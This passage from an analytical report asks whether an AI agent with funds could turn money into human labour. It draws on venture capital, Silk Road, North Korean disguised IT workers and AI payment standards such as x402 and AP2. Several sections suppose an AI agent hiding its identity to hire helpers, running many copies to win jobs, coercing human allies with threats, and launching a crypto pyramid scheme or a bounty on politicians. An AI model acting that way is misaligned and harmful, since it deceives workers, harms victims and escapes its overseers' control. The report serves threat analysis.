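Kaplan and Stromberg compared these terms with economic theory. Founders of companies without revenue had more of their shares at risk, as expected if investors knew less about them. Founders who had already taken a company public, or sold one to a public company, faced fewer explicit targets and went longer between funding rounds. In volatile and research-heavy industries, investors relied less on explicit targets and more on the founder staying in the job, which depends on the board's judgement. This fits the multitask theory described earlier, because a target is easier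 to game when it measures the real aim badly. The importance of board control also supports Grossman and Hart's view that contracts leave many decisions open.

These contracts are good evidence of what experienced payers think they need. They can't show that the terms work, because nobody assigned the terms at random, and investors may have put the strictest ones on the companies they trusted least. The 14 firms already had a relationship with the researchers and were probably better than average.

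Specialists had chosen these companies and watched them closely, but most had not produced a payoff when the researchers counted. Of all the companies these firms had ever funded, 16 percent had gone public and another 15 percent had been acquired. Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend (2016), in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, cite a finding that first-round investors don't get their money back in 38 percent of acquisitions. If that rate applied here, only about a quarter of the companies had gone public or sold for enough to repay their first investors, although some of the others may have succeeded later.

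### What an investor's visits are worth

It is hard to tell whether investors help companies by watching them, because they may pick companies that would have done well anyway. Bernstein and colleagues addressed this problem by studying new airline routes, which made it easier for investors to visit companies they had already chosen.

One of their examples is Anesta, a drug company in Salt Lake City whose investor was in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Until Delta introduced a direct flight from Boston in 1988, the quickest route between the two required changing planes in Chicago. The researchers compared the change in Anesta's patents after 1988 with the change over the same years at companies whose travel times had not yet fallen. They also allowed for anything that, in a given year, affected every company in Salt Lake City or every company with an investor near Boston. The data covered nearly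 23,000 American companies from 1977 to 2006, and 1,131 pairs of investor and company gained a faster route. The average saving was 126 minutes per round trip, which can allow an investor to fly home the same day instead of staying overnight.

After a faster flight route opened, companies produced 3.1 percent more patents, and each patent received 5.8 percent more citations. The chance of going public in a given year rose by about 1 percentage point, and the chance of either going public or selling for a substantial price rose by 1.4 points. Most of the effect came one to two years after the flights began.

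Several checks support the idea that the investor's involvement made the difference. Faster routes to the lead investor, who does most of the supervising, had an effect, but faster routes to the company's other investors, or to a city with many investors who had no stake in the company, had no measurable effect. The result also held for routes that opened because an airline had merged or set up a new hub, which no small company could have arranged.

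The researchers couldn't observe the visits, so they surveyed investors who had graduated from their universities. Of the 306 who replied, 83 percent agreed that a new direct flight would make them visit a company more often. Only 14.5 percent of the investors they contacted replied, and 70 percent of the American respondents were in California, so the survey is weaker evidence than the patents.

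The study gives good evidence that supervision matters even after the money is in place, at least for American start-ups whose investors had to fly to visit them. The effect is modest, and the researchers' rough calculation suggested that hiring extra partners just to get it wouldn't have been worth the expense for an investor. The study also compared companies whose investors could visit more or less easily, not supervised companies with unsupervised ones. An AI investor could read a company's accounts remotely every hour, but it is unclear whether that would replace meeting the founders in person, because the study varied only the ease of travel.

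### Better management of the same workers

A payer who has hired a workforce and appointed its managers can still get very different amounts of work from it. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Does management matter?*, a randomised trial in 28 Indian textile plants. The plants belonged to 17 family-owned firms near Mumbai, which wove cotton cloth and averaged about 270 employees.

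Consultants spent a month in every plant in the trial, diagnosing problems and recommending changes. They stayed another four months in the treatment plants to help make the changes. They concentrated on 38 routine practices, such as servicing machines regularly, recording defects, tracking yarn and paying people for performance. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports that 93 percent of the treatment plants already recorded quality defects, but only 29 percent looked at the records daily, and none had a standard system for acting on them.

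The treatment plants raised their use of the 38 practices by 38 percentage points, and the control plants raised theirs by 12. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year as defects, idle machines and unused stock fell, and within three years the treatment firms had opened more plants. The estimated gain in profit was about $325,000 per plant a year. An earlier version of the study, *Does management matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2010), put the productivity gain at 11 percent, so the figure depends somewhat on the data and method.

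Consulting of this kind would have cost a firm about $250,000 at commercial rates and, on the later profit estimate, would have paid for itself in roughly nine months. The firms had average sales of $7.5 million a year, so many could presumably have raised the money. The researchers thought the firms hadn't bought the help mainly because the owners didn't know about some of the practices or didn't believe they would make a difference. Like Langley, the owners hadn't recognised what they needed to buy. Many said their quality was as good as that of other local firms.

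Once owners could see from better records what was happening in a plant, they also let its managers decide more about hiring, investment and pay. This is some of the best evidence that employers can delegate more when work is easier to check, and an employer who can't delegate can't employ many people. Even an AI agent that could check work easily would need managers to act on what it found.

When the researchers returned in 2017, the treatment plants had dropped some of the practices. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average score had risen from 0.25 to 0.60 during the trial and had since fallen to 0.46. The control plants' score had also fallen, so the gap between the two groups was still about 20 percentage points. Output per worker was 35 percent higher in the treatment firms. Plants were more likely to drop a practice when the plant manager changed or the directors were busy. One firm was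 closing because its owner had died without a close male relative to take over, and his widow was selling the site for housing. The firm had survived for more than 30 years, but its machines, customers and trained workers were not enough to keep it going without him.

The researchers assigned the consultants' help at random, so the trial is strong evidence that the help caused the gains. Its main weakness is that it was small. The owners had also volunteered, and all were in one industry and one part of India, where badly run firms faced little competition. Consultants might find less to improve in a well-run factory elsewhere.

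### Andrew Carnegie's libraries

Andrew Carnegie, who made his fortune in steel, paid for about 2,500 public libraries between the 1880s and the 1920s, nearly 1,700 of them in the United States. He endowed a few early ones in steel towns around Pittsburgh, but from the late 1890s he left most of the long-term cost to others. His standard offer was to pay for the building if the town supplied a site and promised to spend at least 10 percent of his gift every year on books, staff and maintenance. His secretary, James Bertram, handled most of the applications by post.

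Carnegie gave a town $10,000 for a library only if it promised to spend at least $1,000 a year from its taxes on running it. After ten years the taxpayers would have spent as much as he had. To provide that $1,000 a year forever himself, Carnegie would have needed an endowment of $25,000 at 4 percent interest, bringing his total to $35,000 per library. The condition therefore let him build three and a half times as many libraries with the same money.

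Carnegie gave about $41 million for the American buildings, which implies at least $4.1 million a year in local taxes once they were all open. That money employed librarians and caretakers he never hired or supervised, and many towns went on paying them long after his death in 1919. This is an unusually clear case of someone using his own money to direct how other people's money was spent. It worked because town councils could raise taxes and bind themselves by a public vote, and because many townspeople wanted a library anyway. Some towns would no doubt have built one without him, so not all of the later spending was his doing.

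Carnegie gave up much of his control in return. The towns owned the buildings, and once he had paid for one, he had little means of making a later council keep the town's promise. Venture investors avoid this problem by paying in stages, but that suits libraries less well because a half-finished building is of little use to a town. The economist Alvin Johnson inspected about 100 of the libraries for the Carnegie Corporation, the foundation that had taken over the gifts, and found that many lacked trained librarians. The foundation stopped offering new buildings in 1917.

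Carnegie's name attracted some towns but put off others. In 1904 voters in Wheeling, West Virginia, rejected the tax needed for one of his libraries. Trade unions, which still remembered the violent 1892 strike at his Homestead steelworks, had campaigned against it.

### What came with the money

In all of these cases the payer had more than money. Langley got his grant because he had flown a model and ran the country's leading scientific institution. A town council could check that Carnegie had paid for libraries elsewhere. Venture investors can sue over a broken contract, sit on a board, and dismiss the chief executive in person. Musk and Bezos were already well known when they began hiring rocket engineers, and some of those engineers would have worked on reusable rockets for less than they could earn elsewhere.

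The Indian trial best illustrates how little money may do alone. The consulting was free, and the researchers had chosen an expensive international firm partly because owners would trust it. They also sent interested owners a personally signed letter from Stanford University. Yet Bloom and colleagues report that only 17 of the 66 firms they approached took part. Those that refused usually said they didn't need help or that the project would take too much of senior managers' time, about a day a week. The researchers suspected that some owners were also wary of letting outsiders see their tax affairs. For the 2017 visit, the researchers delayed the work until the same senior consultants were available, because the owners knew them personally.

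None of these studies measured what money does without the payer's reputation. That would require making identical offers from two payers with equal funds, one known to the workers and one unknown, and comparing who accepts and how well they work. Employers who kept their identity secret are a rougher test, because they could not rely on a public reputation but still had human judgement and usually some legal standing.

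## What cases of anonymous employers and disguised workers show

An AI agent acting without a legal owner might have money, but it would have no name that a worker could look up or sue. Some people have deliberately put themselves in a similar position by hiding who they were while they made fortunes, hired staff or drew salaries. Court records, official statements and academic studies describe how well this worked.

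### Satoshi Nakamoto's unspent coins

Satoshi Nakamoto is the pseudonym of the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who launched the cryptocurrency in January 2009 and withdrew from it in about 2011. AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, is among those that cite him as proof that a fortune needs no known person behind it. (Nobody knows whether Satoshi is a man, a woman or a group.)

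Estimates of the fortune are based on a trace left by early mining software. In 2009, the first computer to solve a puzzle by trial and error added a block of transactions to the public ledger and earned its owner 50 new bitcoins. The software also wrote a counter into each block, which climbed while the program ran and fell back to near zero when it restarted. Most miners restarted often, but one machine ran for four to six days at a time, so its blocks form long rising lines on a graph. The researcher Sergio Demián Lerner noticed the lines in 2013 and estimated that the machine had mined about a million bitcoins.

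The most recent count is in *How much bitcoin does Satoshi own, and has any of it moved?*, an audit by Bitquery, a company that indexes blockchain data. Bitquery rebuilt the pattern from the raw blocks and found that 1,023,352 of the machine's coins had never moved as of 1 September 2026, when they were worth about $79 billion. Published estimates of the total mined range from about 0.6 million to 1.17 million coins, mainly because the pattern is faint in the later months. Of the 1,097,652 coins on a public list, only 1,550 have ever moved, and none has moved since December 2017.

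The evidence linking the machine to Satoshi is circumstantial. The pattern begins when the network does, and Satoshi is known to have sent two early payments from the machine's coins. Blockworks' *Why Satoshi might still hold the keys to $123B BTC* expresses the same reservation but finds the theory convincing.

At $25 an hour, $79 billion would buy about 1.6 million person-years of work, but as far as anyone can tell from the ledger, the coins have bought almost none. The most the miner is known to have moved at once was 600 coins, on 17 May 2010, and Bitquery could not tell whether he was paying someone or moving money between his own wallets. Five days later a programmer in Florida paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas worth about $41. At that rate the 600 coins were worth about $2.50, which was hardly enough to hire anyone.

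Satoshi's case therefore shows that an unidentified person can acquire a fortune, but not that they can turn it into other people's labour. The owner may have died or lost the secret keys, so the fortune may not even be spendable. Spending it would also attract attention. When five wallets from early 2009 moved about $16 million in September 2024, people immediately asked whether Satoshi was back, although the coins were probably someone else's. Returning would make Satoshi a target for criminals and governments (Fortune, 2024). Selling a million coins would also push down the price, so they would fetch less than $79 billion.

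Some online commenters argue that the owner may be an AI, because any human would have spent some of the money by now. But death, lost keys or fear of exposure would explain the unspent money just as well, and no AI system of 2009 could have invented Bitcoin.

Satoshi got strangers to work for him without spending his fortune. Volunteers such as the programmer Hal Finney tested and improved the software without pay. The software also pays miners by giving new coins to anyone whose computer solves the next puzzle. This works without trust or courts because any computer can check a solution almost instantly. Mining is better evidence than the unspent coins that someone anonymous can use money to get work done, but it covers a single task that Satoshi fixed at the start, and he couldn't have redirected the miners to other kinds of work.

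### Silk Road as an employer

Silk Road was a website where people bought and sold illegal drugs for bitcoin. Ross Ulbricht opened it in 2011 and ran it as "Dread Pirate Roberts" until the FBI arrested him in October 2013. He hired a small staff online to answer customers, settle disputes and moderate the forum. Prosecutors said three of these workers, none of whom had met him, earned between $50,000 and $75,000 a year.

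Ulbricht's money did turn his decisions into other people's labour. His staff worked for months, and he could check their work because it took place on his own website. He paid regular salaries, so both sides had something to lose by cheating. But the two sides were not equally anonymous, because he asked staff for copies of their identity documents and gave them nothing comparable.

Even so, Ulbricht didn't always know whom he was employing. In the summer of 2013 an investigator from the Department of Homeland Security took over a staff member's account and drew the salary. Ulbricht was chatting online with the investigator when the FBI moved in to arrest him.

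Ulbricht did much worse when he tried to buy something he couldn't observe. Early in 2013 about $350,000 in bitcoin disappeared from the site, and he blamed an employee, Curtis Green. The thief was a Secret Service agent on the investigation who had used Green's access. According to prosecutors, Ulbricht paid a supposed drug trafficker $80,000 to have Green killed, half beforehand and half afterwards. The trafficker was an undercover federal agent, and investigators faked photographs of Green's death.

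Within weeks, someone threatened to publish the names of Silk Road's customers. Prosecutors said Ulbricht paid about $650,000 to have the blackmailer and four other people killed. Canadian police found no matching killings, and the whole affair was probably a swindle. In all, he apparently paid about $730,000 for six murders, none of which took place.

The jury that convicted Ulbricht in 2015 of running the site did not try him for murder. The judge who gave him a life sentence found that he had commissioned killings, but prosecutors dropped a separate murder-for-hire charge in 2018. President Trump pardoned him in January 2025.

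A simple calculation shows why the same payer could run a help desk and yet lose every dollar he spent on violence. Suppose an honest job costs the hired party C and a convincing fake costs f. The payer spots a fake with probability q, and then withholds money and future work worth R. Faking saves C − f but loses q·R on average. A hired party who cares only about money will therefore do the job only if

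q·R > C − f

Suppose a website repair costs $400 to do and $50 to fake, and R is $1,000. The repairer does the work if the chance of getting caught faking it is above 35 percent, and a payer who can open the website has a much better chance than that of catching a fake. A killer would risk life in prison, so C is enormous, while a photograph is easy to stage. Ulbricht couldn't visit the scene, and sending someone else would have added a witness. He also couldn't ask a court for his money back. Withholding half the payment until he received a photograph didn't help, because the photograph could be staged.

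Customers on the same site usually fared better, although they couldn't sue either. The computer scientist Nicolas Christin, who tracked Silk Road's public listings for several months in 2012, found that nearly 98 percent of buyers' ratings were positive. That figure probably overstates how satisfied buyers were, since people who felt cheated may have left without posting a rating. The site normally held the payment in escrow, and a buyer could see whether a parcel had arrived. The staff's work, the drug sales and the supposed murders all involved anonymity, so anonymity alone can't explain why the murders were fictitious.

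An AI payer could test software as easily as Ulbricht could read his staff's messages. To check physical work, it might have little more than a photograph or the worker's report, and image generators have made photographs easier to fake than they were in 2013. It could pay a second worker to inspect the first one's work, as long as the work was legal and the two didn't collude.

### Small jobs for strangers

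Most people who hire strangers online want something much smaller. Marti Motoyama and co-authors studied more than seven years of postings on Freelancer.com, where anyone can advertise a task and freelancers bid for it, in *Dirty Jobs* (2011). About 30 percent of the jobs involved abuse of web services, according to Mehta and Deshkumar's summary of this line of research in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). Typical abusive jobs were creating accounts in bulk, faking popularity on social networks and solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep software out.

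q is high for these jobs because a buyer can count the accounts or try the CAPTCHA answers at once. The jobs can also be very cheap. In a separate study of CAPTCHA solving, Motoyama and other researchers found prices as low as $1 per thousand puzzles.

Motoyama's team also posted jobs of its own, so it had direct evidence that workers would take them. But the 30 percent figure is a share of advertisements, so we can't tell from it how many found a worker or how much money changed hands, and it is now 15 years old. The buyers also relied on a company's website and payment system. A freelancer who knew nothing about a buyer could still check the buyer's ratings and complain to the company.

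Workers on such sites see the task but often not the reason for it. Mehta and Deshkumar make the same point about a newer marketplace where software can post bounties, and add that workers there can't reliably tell whether a human is hiring them. For small jobs, not knowing these things seems to deter too few workers to matter.

### North Korea's disguised workers

North Korea sends out thousands of computer specialists to get remote jobs with foreign companies. Sanctions prevent American firms from hiring them openly, so they use stolen, borrowed or invented identities. They can do at least some of the work, but they aren't the person the employer thinks it has hired. An AI agent that applied for a salaried job on its own account would have the same problem.

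The latest large action came on 13 October 2026, when the US Justice Department (2026) announced two arrests and charges against 14 people in a scheme that affected more than 70 companies. The FBI had also searched over 40 homes in Texas suspected of being "laptop farms", where Americans keep company laptops running for workers abroad. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* that prosecutors say the charged group earned more than $3 million.

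Those charges are not convictions. In May 2026, the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* described Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince as the seventh and eighth American laptop hosts sentenced in five months. A month earlier, the department had announced sentences for two New Jersey men whose scheme used the identities of at least 80 Americans. The IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme aimed at denying revenue* (2024) describes the charges that began the largest of the cases below.

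| Case | Firms | Revenue | Average per firm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, charges in May 2024 | Over 300 | About $17 million | About $55,000 | Main helper got 8½ years in July 2025 |
| New Jersey, April 2026 | Over 100 | Over $5 million | About $50,000 | Two helpers got 9 years and nearly 8 years |
| Tennessee and New York, May 2026 | Nearly 70 | Over $1.2 million | About $17,000 | Two helpers got 18 months each |
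| Ohio, October 2026 | Over 70 | About $3 million | About $43,000 | 14 people face charges |

The averages are low for American programming jobs, so many of these jobs were probably short or part-time. An applicant may pass one round of checks and fail the next. In October 2026 John Kurrle, a Virginia man who had worked for a defence contractor, pleaded guilty to letting other people use his identity. Potomac Local's *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme* (2026) reports that the job applications led to nine offers. According to a statement of facts in the case, which 조 describes in *미 방산업체 직원, 북한 IT 취업 사기 조력 혐의 인정* for Voice of America's Korean service, Kurrle submitted or helped to submit at least 88 applications, and the offers were for $120,000 to $190,000 a year. One company withdrew its offer because the man on the video call didn't match Kurrle's age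 and appearance. In another job, a conspirator worked for about three weeks and earned just over $4,807 before tax.

### What the helpers provide

The scheme depends on helpers inside the United States. The security company CrowdStrike, quoted in Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026), says they solve physical, financial and legal problems that the workers can't easily overcome from abroad. For example, someone has to receive the employer's laptop and pass the identity checks.

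The workers now also pay Americans to appear on camera, sit through interviews, and give urine samples or fingerprints, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). An AI system may be able to imitate a face on a video call, but it would have to hire a person to give a urine sample or fingerprints.

This help has been cheap. Prince received $89,000 from a group of workers, roughly 9 percent of their combined salaries of about $943,000, although other helpers in his case may have taken more. Knoot received $15,100, roughly 6 percent of salaries of about $250,000. His fee came to about $840 for each month of his prison sentence, and the court made him forfeit it. The FBI says the workers look for people in financial trouble, who may be more willing to accept a bad bargain. Helpers may ask for more as prison sentences become better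 known.

Some helpers don't know whom they are helping. Kurrle said he hadn't known of any link to North Korea, though he didn't deny that the scheme might have benefited it. If he was telling the truth, he was in the same position as someone paid by an AI that hid its identity.

The disguised workers have also become anonymous employers. The FBI says they increasingly win a job and then pay freelancers, usually in or near Pakistan, India or Nigeria, a fraction of the salary to do the work. They also pay people to send applications and attend interviews. They therefore use money earned under one false identity to hire the people who get and do the next job. Of these cases, this is the closest to what an AI agent with a budget might do, and it appears to work for routine computing tasks, whose results a skilled buyer can inspect.

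Helpers can also walk away, since they keep the laptop at home and sometimes hold the bank account, and a worker in hiding can't sue them. The FBI reports that some workers have threatened violence to keep Americans involved. Karnofsky suggested that AI systems might control human allies in the same way, although a threat works only if the person believes the other side can carry it out.

After the workers are paid, somebody has to get the money to North Korea. CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme* describes a Russian intermediary who had processed nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency conversions for North Korean officials since January 2025. The FBI estimates that the government takes 85 to 90 percent of the revenue, so the workers control little of what they earn.

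North Korea trains its workers, organises them in teams and can replace anyone who gets caught. A lone AI agent would lack some of these advantages. It could perhaps compensate by running many copies of itself, but to get a salaried American job, each copy would still need a name and an address where the employer could send a laptop.

### Cases that never come to light

Prosecutors can describe only the schemes they find. The four cases in the table brought in about $26 million over several years. CBN News' *DOJ Breaks Up North Korean Scheme that Stole Nearly $1 Billion* reports a US Treasury estimate that North Korea's remote workers earned more than $800 million in 2024. (The headline wrongly attributes the larger sum to the group in the latest arrests.) The four cases' total is about 3 percent of that one-year estimate. The estimate may be quite inaccurate, but it would have to be far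 too high for these cases to represent most of the activity.

CrowdStrike found about two new cases a day in September 2026. Adam Meyers, its head of counter-adversary operations, told Volz that it is hard to know how common laptop farms are (*FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*). Arrests haven't ended the business. The Justice Department announced the seizure of about 200 computers in June 2025, and the FBI took a similar number of devices in Texas 15 months later.

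Suppose 1,000 people hire workers in secret, and half of them make a serious mistake. Investigators catch 200 of those who made a mistake and 10 of those who didn't. The other 79 percent are never caught. But someone reading the court files would see only the 210 cases, 95 percent of them with a serious mistake, and might conclude that secrecy nearly always fails.

Convictions are also skewed towards people the police can reach. Everyone sentenced in the table was a helper in the United States, while two North Koreans charged in Prince's case are still fugitives. So the records are better evidence of the risk to helpers than of the risk to those who hire them. If an AI agent were paying the helpers, a court could still imprison them, but it could imprison someone for the agent's part only if it could hold the operator responsible.

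The bias runs both ways. Some hidden payers never get a reply to their offers, or lose their money to a swindler and keep quiet, and prosecutors don't hear of them either. Satoshi's fortune is famous partly because it is unusual. Records from a whole marketplace, like those Motoyama and co-authors used, avoid part of this problem because they include buyers nobody investigated and offers nobody accepted.

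## How an AI can hold or direct funds, according to technical and legal documents

The North Korean workers needed borrowed names and American helpers to collect their salaries, but software can receive and spend money in several ways that require less. Product manuals, payment standards and company statutes describe these methods. They are good evidence of what engineers have designed and what the law permits, but not of how many people use any of it. For each method, the useful questions are who has custody of the money, who legally owns it and who can stop a payment.

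### A cryptocurrency wallet

A wallet begins with a random number. Software picks a secret whole number k, which may be as large as about 2²⁵⁶, and multiplies a fixed point G on a mathematical curve by it. The result is the public key:

K = k·G

Computing the public key K from the private key k takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to compute k from K. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, an account's address is part of a hash of K. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from longer data.) Opening an account requires no name or passport, so an AI agent that can run a few lines of code can open one without help.

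To pay someone, the software writes a message stating the amount and the recipient's address, and uses k to compute a signature. Anyone with K can check that the signer had k and that nobody has altered the message since. The computers that maintain the blockchain carry out the transfer if the signature is valid and the account has enough money. The signature doesn't show whether a person or a program made it.

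Companies that sell wallets for AI agents often keep the wallet's secret key away from the agent. MetaMask's *Design server wallets* describes a wallet whose secret key stays inside a sealed part of a remote computer. The agent has a different key, which proves only who is asking for a signature. MetaMask also offers a mode in which the user supplies an existing wallet's secret phrase and keeps it on their own computer. An agent that could read that phrase would have custody of the wallet's funds.

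Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, offers a similar range of arrangements. Coinbase's *Security* explains that neither Coinbase nor Amazon, whose computers it uses, can read the keys in its sealed wallets. The developer holds a separate credential that authorises signatures, and can delete and replace it if he loses it. Coinbase checks every transfer against the US sanctions list before sending it. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet* describes a product in which the user funds the wallet and sets limits, and the AI agent never handles a key. Coinbase also lets an AI agent trade and pay from the user's existing account, without a new wallet. A claim that an AI "has a wallet" can therefore mean that it has full custody or only that it may spend some of its user's balance.

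The legal owner is a person or company in all of these arrangements, because software can't own property under current US law. If an AI agent created its own key and earned everything in the account, its operator would most likely be the owner, though a court might have to decide.

### Paying over the web with x402

The designers of the web reserved a status code, 402, for "Payment Required", but charging a few cents per page never caught on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies combine, explains that people found it tiresome to decide whether each page was worth the money. Software can make such decisions by rule. Coinbase developed x402, a standard that uses the 402 code. According to Coinbase's *How x402 works*, a payment goes roughly as follows.

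1. An AI agent asks a server for something, such as a company's credit record.
2. The server replies with the price, the recipient and the kinds of payment it accepts.
3. The AI agent signs a payment and sends the request again with the signature attached.
4. A facilitator, which is a payment service acting for the seller, checks the signature.
5. The server does the work.
6. The facilitator submits the transfer, and the server hands over the result.

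The usual currency is USDC, a stablecoin that Circle issues. In the version that Fireblocks' *x402 concepts* describes, each signature covers one transfer of a specific amount, so the seller can't use it to take more. The facilitator never holds the money, and the buyer needs no account with the seller, according to Cloudflare's guide. Nobody can reverse a completed transfer, although Circle can freeze the tokens.

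x402 deals with two of the steps of conversion, agreeing a price and paying. It does much less for checking the work. The buyer commits the money before he sees the result, and the basic exchange has no stage at which he can reject it. For a five-cent credit record this hardly matters, since the AI agent can stop buying from a bad seller. For a $2,000 design it matters a great deal. Any service that a computer can reach over the web can be the seller, according to Circle, so a human translator could charge this way, but she would need a website that handled it for her. An AI agent could also simply send USDC to her address and hope for the best.

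Developers can use x402 now. The Linux Foundation (2026), which looks after many shared software projects, announced in July that a new 40-member body was running the standard. Its members include Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, and the standard now covers cards as well as stablecoins. Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments* shows that the company's toolkit supports both x402 and another standard, the Machine Payments Protocol. But a company can join such a body at little cost, and Allen and colleagues judged in August 2026 that cryptocurrency still lacked significant traction in payments. They wanted its promoters to measure its benefits over ordinary payment systems, not only show that such payments are possible.

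### Permission to spend from a card

With a card, the money or credit stays with a bank, and the AI agent gets permission to spend some of it. The merchant then has to know that the permission is real. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, handles this with signed permissions called mandates. As UCP's *AP2 Mandates* puts it, a checkout mandate protects the business and a payment mandate protects the funds. (UCP is a companion standard for the shopping itself.)

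Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user could have an AI agent book a plumber for Friday, for at most $300, without approving the booking himself.

1. The AI agent drafts the conditions: one of three named firms, Friday, no more than $300.
2. The user reads them on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model in it, and approves them. The signed conditions contain the AI agent's public key, so another program can't use them.
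3. One of the firms has a free slot at $240. Its website sends the AI agent a signed checkout with the price and time.
4. The AI agent signs two final mandates, which contain a hash of that exact checkout.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the card details, checks that the payment meets the user's conditions and releases a credential for it.
6. The firm checks the purchase against the conditions too. Its payment processor takes the money, and both issue signed receipts.

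If the user is present, he sees the $240 booking and approves that instead of the conditions.

AP2 treats the AI agent as a possible attacker. Ordinary code has to perform every check, even when a merchant uses a language model to talk to customers. The agent may not present the same permission for a second booking unless it has received a rejection for the first. The bank keeps custody of the money and the user remains its legal owner, while the credential provider, the card network, the merchant and the processor can each refuse the payment. Afterwards, the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what each party saw, including that the user ordered a plumber, but AP2 doesn't lay down who wins a dispute, such as one over bad plumbing work.

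AP2 works well for buying a finished task at a stated price, but poorly for employing someone. In Coase's account of employment, the employer signs one contract and decides later what the worker will do, so on most days there is no checkout to approve.

Visa and Mastercard each announced a payment scheme for AI agents in April 2025. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, launched one with OpenAI that September. All three replace the card number with a token, a substitute credential that works only within limits. Stripe's token, for example, can be used with one seller, up to a maximum amount, until it expires. The user authorises the token and the AI service passes it to the seller, who can charge the card without seeing its number.

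The schemes also give merchants different information. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol signs each web request to identify the AI agent, which AP2 alone does not do, according to *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a guide from the payments company Eco. Mastercard worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, a signed record of what the user asked for. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, reports that a new version of AP2 added payments with no human present, such as buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

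No single set of rules covers all this yet. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body best known for replacing passwords with passkeys, began developing a common specification from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group. AP2 is published at version 0.2, and companies can build on it.

### A company's own account

A company can also give an AI agent a card number or a bank login under the company's name. The bank's customer is the company, and real people identified themselves when they opened the account. The company legally owns the funds, and the bank has custody of them. Any officer with the right access can cancel the card or change the password, and the bank can refuse a payment. A company that keeps cryptocurrency can similarly use Fireblocks to let an AI agent sign x402 payments through the company's vault.

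A company usually bears the loss if its AI agent makes a mistake. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs business bank transfers in the United States, a company is generally bound by a payment order that passes the security procedure it agreed with its bank, as long as the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank acts in good faith. An order from an AI agent with a valid login will pass the procedure even if the agent is paying the wrong contractor.

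The same goes for contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law of 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. An AI agent could hire a contractor in the company's name, and the company would have to pay. The agent could also run the company's payroll and withhold tax, and workers would know whom to sue. Of the three routes, this one brings an AI closest to a human manager's command over labour, although the AI never holds any money.

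| Route | Custody | Legal owner | Who can stop a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet whose key the AI agent holds | AI agent | Most likely the operator | Whoever runs the server, before signing; the stablecoin's issuer can freeze tokens |
| Wallet on a company's sealed computer | Shared: the computer holds the key, the operator authorises its use | User or operator | Operator, wallet company, stablecoin issuer |
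| Card with a signed permission | Bank or card issuer | User | User, bank, card network, merchant |
| Company account | Bank | Company | Company's officers, bank |

### Does cryptocurrency create new kinds of harm?

Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that this access can lead to harms that don't arise when AI agents use ordinary money. They base this argument on four properties of blockchains. No institution controls the system, so no bank or government can halt a transfer. Transfers are irreversible, and in most cases nobody can delete a smart contract after its release. Accounts carry pseudonyms instead of names. Strangers can trade without trusting one another, because a smart contract can guarantee payment.

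Marino and Juels use their main example to explain three categories of harm. In it, an operator tells an AI agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

They call the first "autonomy". Nobody can take the pyramid scheme down, so it may go on attracting victims after the AI agent has stopped running. They also count indirect harm under autonomy, such as harmless-looking trading that pays for computers to be used in a cyberattack. Anonymity means that investigators can't trace the scheme to the AI agent that wrote it. Researchers also can't tell how much of the crime on a blockchain AI agents commit and how much people commit, which makes it hard to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

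Automaticity guarantees payment, which makes it easier to recruit collaborators and suppliers. These would include criminals, who have good reason not to trust one another, and honest suppliers of computing power who did not know they were dealing with an AI. Marino and Juels extend the example to a bounty on politicians' lives, which might still attract takers after someone had shut the AI agent down.

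This category bears most directly on hiring people, but a smart contract can pay only for work that it can verify. It gets data about the outside world from a service called an oracle. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can show that a report came from a particular website, but not that the report is true. A smart contract could safely pay for a mathematical proof in a format that a program can check. It would need an inspector's word or a photograph to pay for a mended roof, and faked photographs fooled Ulbricht. The worker would also have to trust the oracle to recognise honest work.

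Marino and Juels concede that people have to exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money somewhere, and that the exchanges that do this can identify customers and refuse them. They also concede that blockchains are public, which sometimes helps investigators find out who is behind a pseudonym, and that some transactions can be stopped or undone. Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, Ethereum has reversed transactions at least once, and some smart contracts have escape hatches. They acknowledge, too, that some people think fears about misaligned AI are overblown.

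They also discuss the objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes committed by a new kind of offender. They answer that AI agents can operate at a much larger scale, make their own kinds of mistakes and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them. This is a reasonable case for expecting more harm, or harm that is harder to predict, but it is weaker evidence that the categories are new. Silk Road's customers already had pseudonyms and irreversible payments in 2011, and automatic bounties have been possible since smart contracts came into use.

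### Automation and independence

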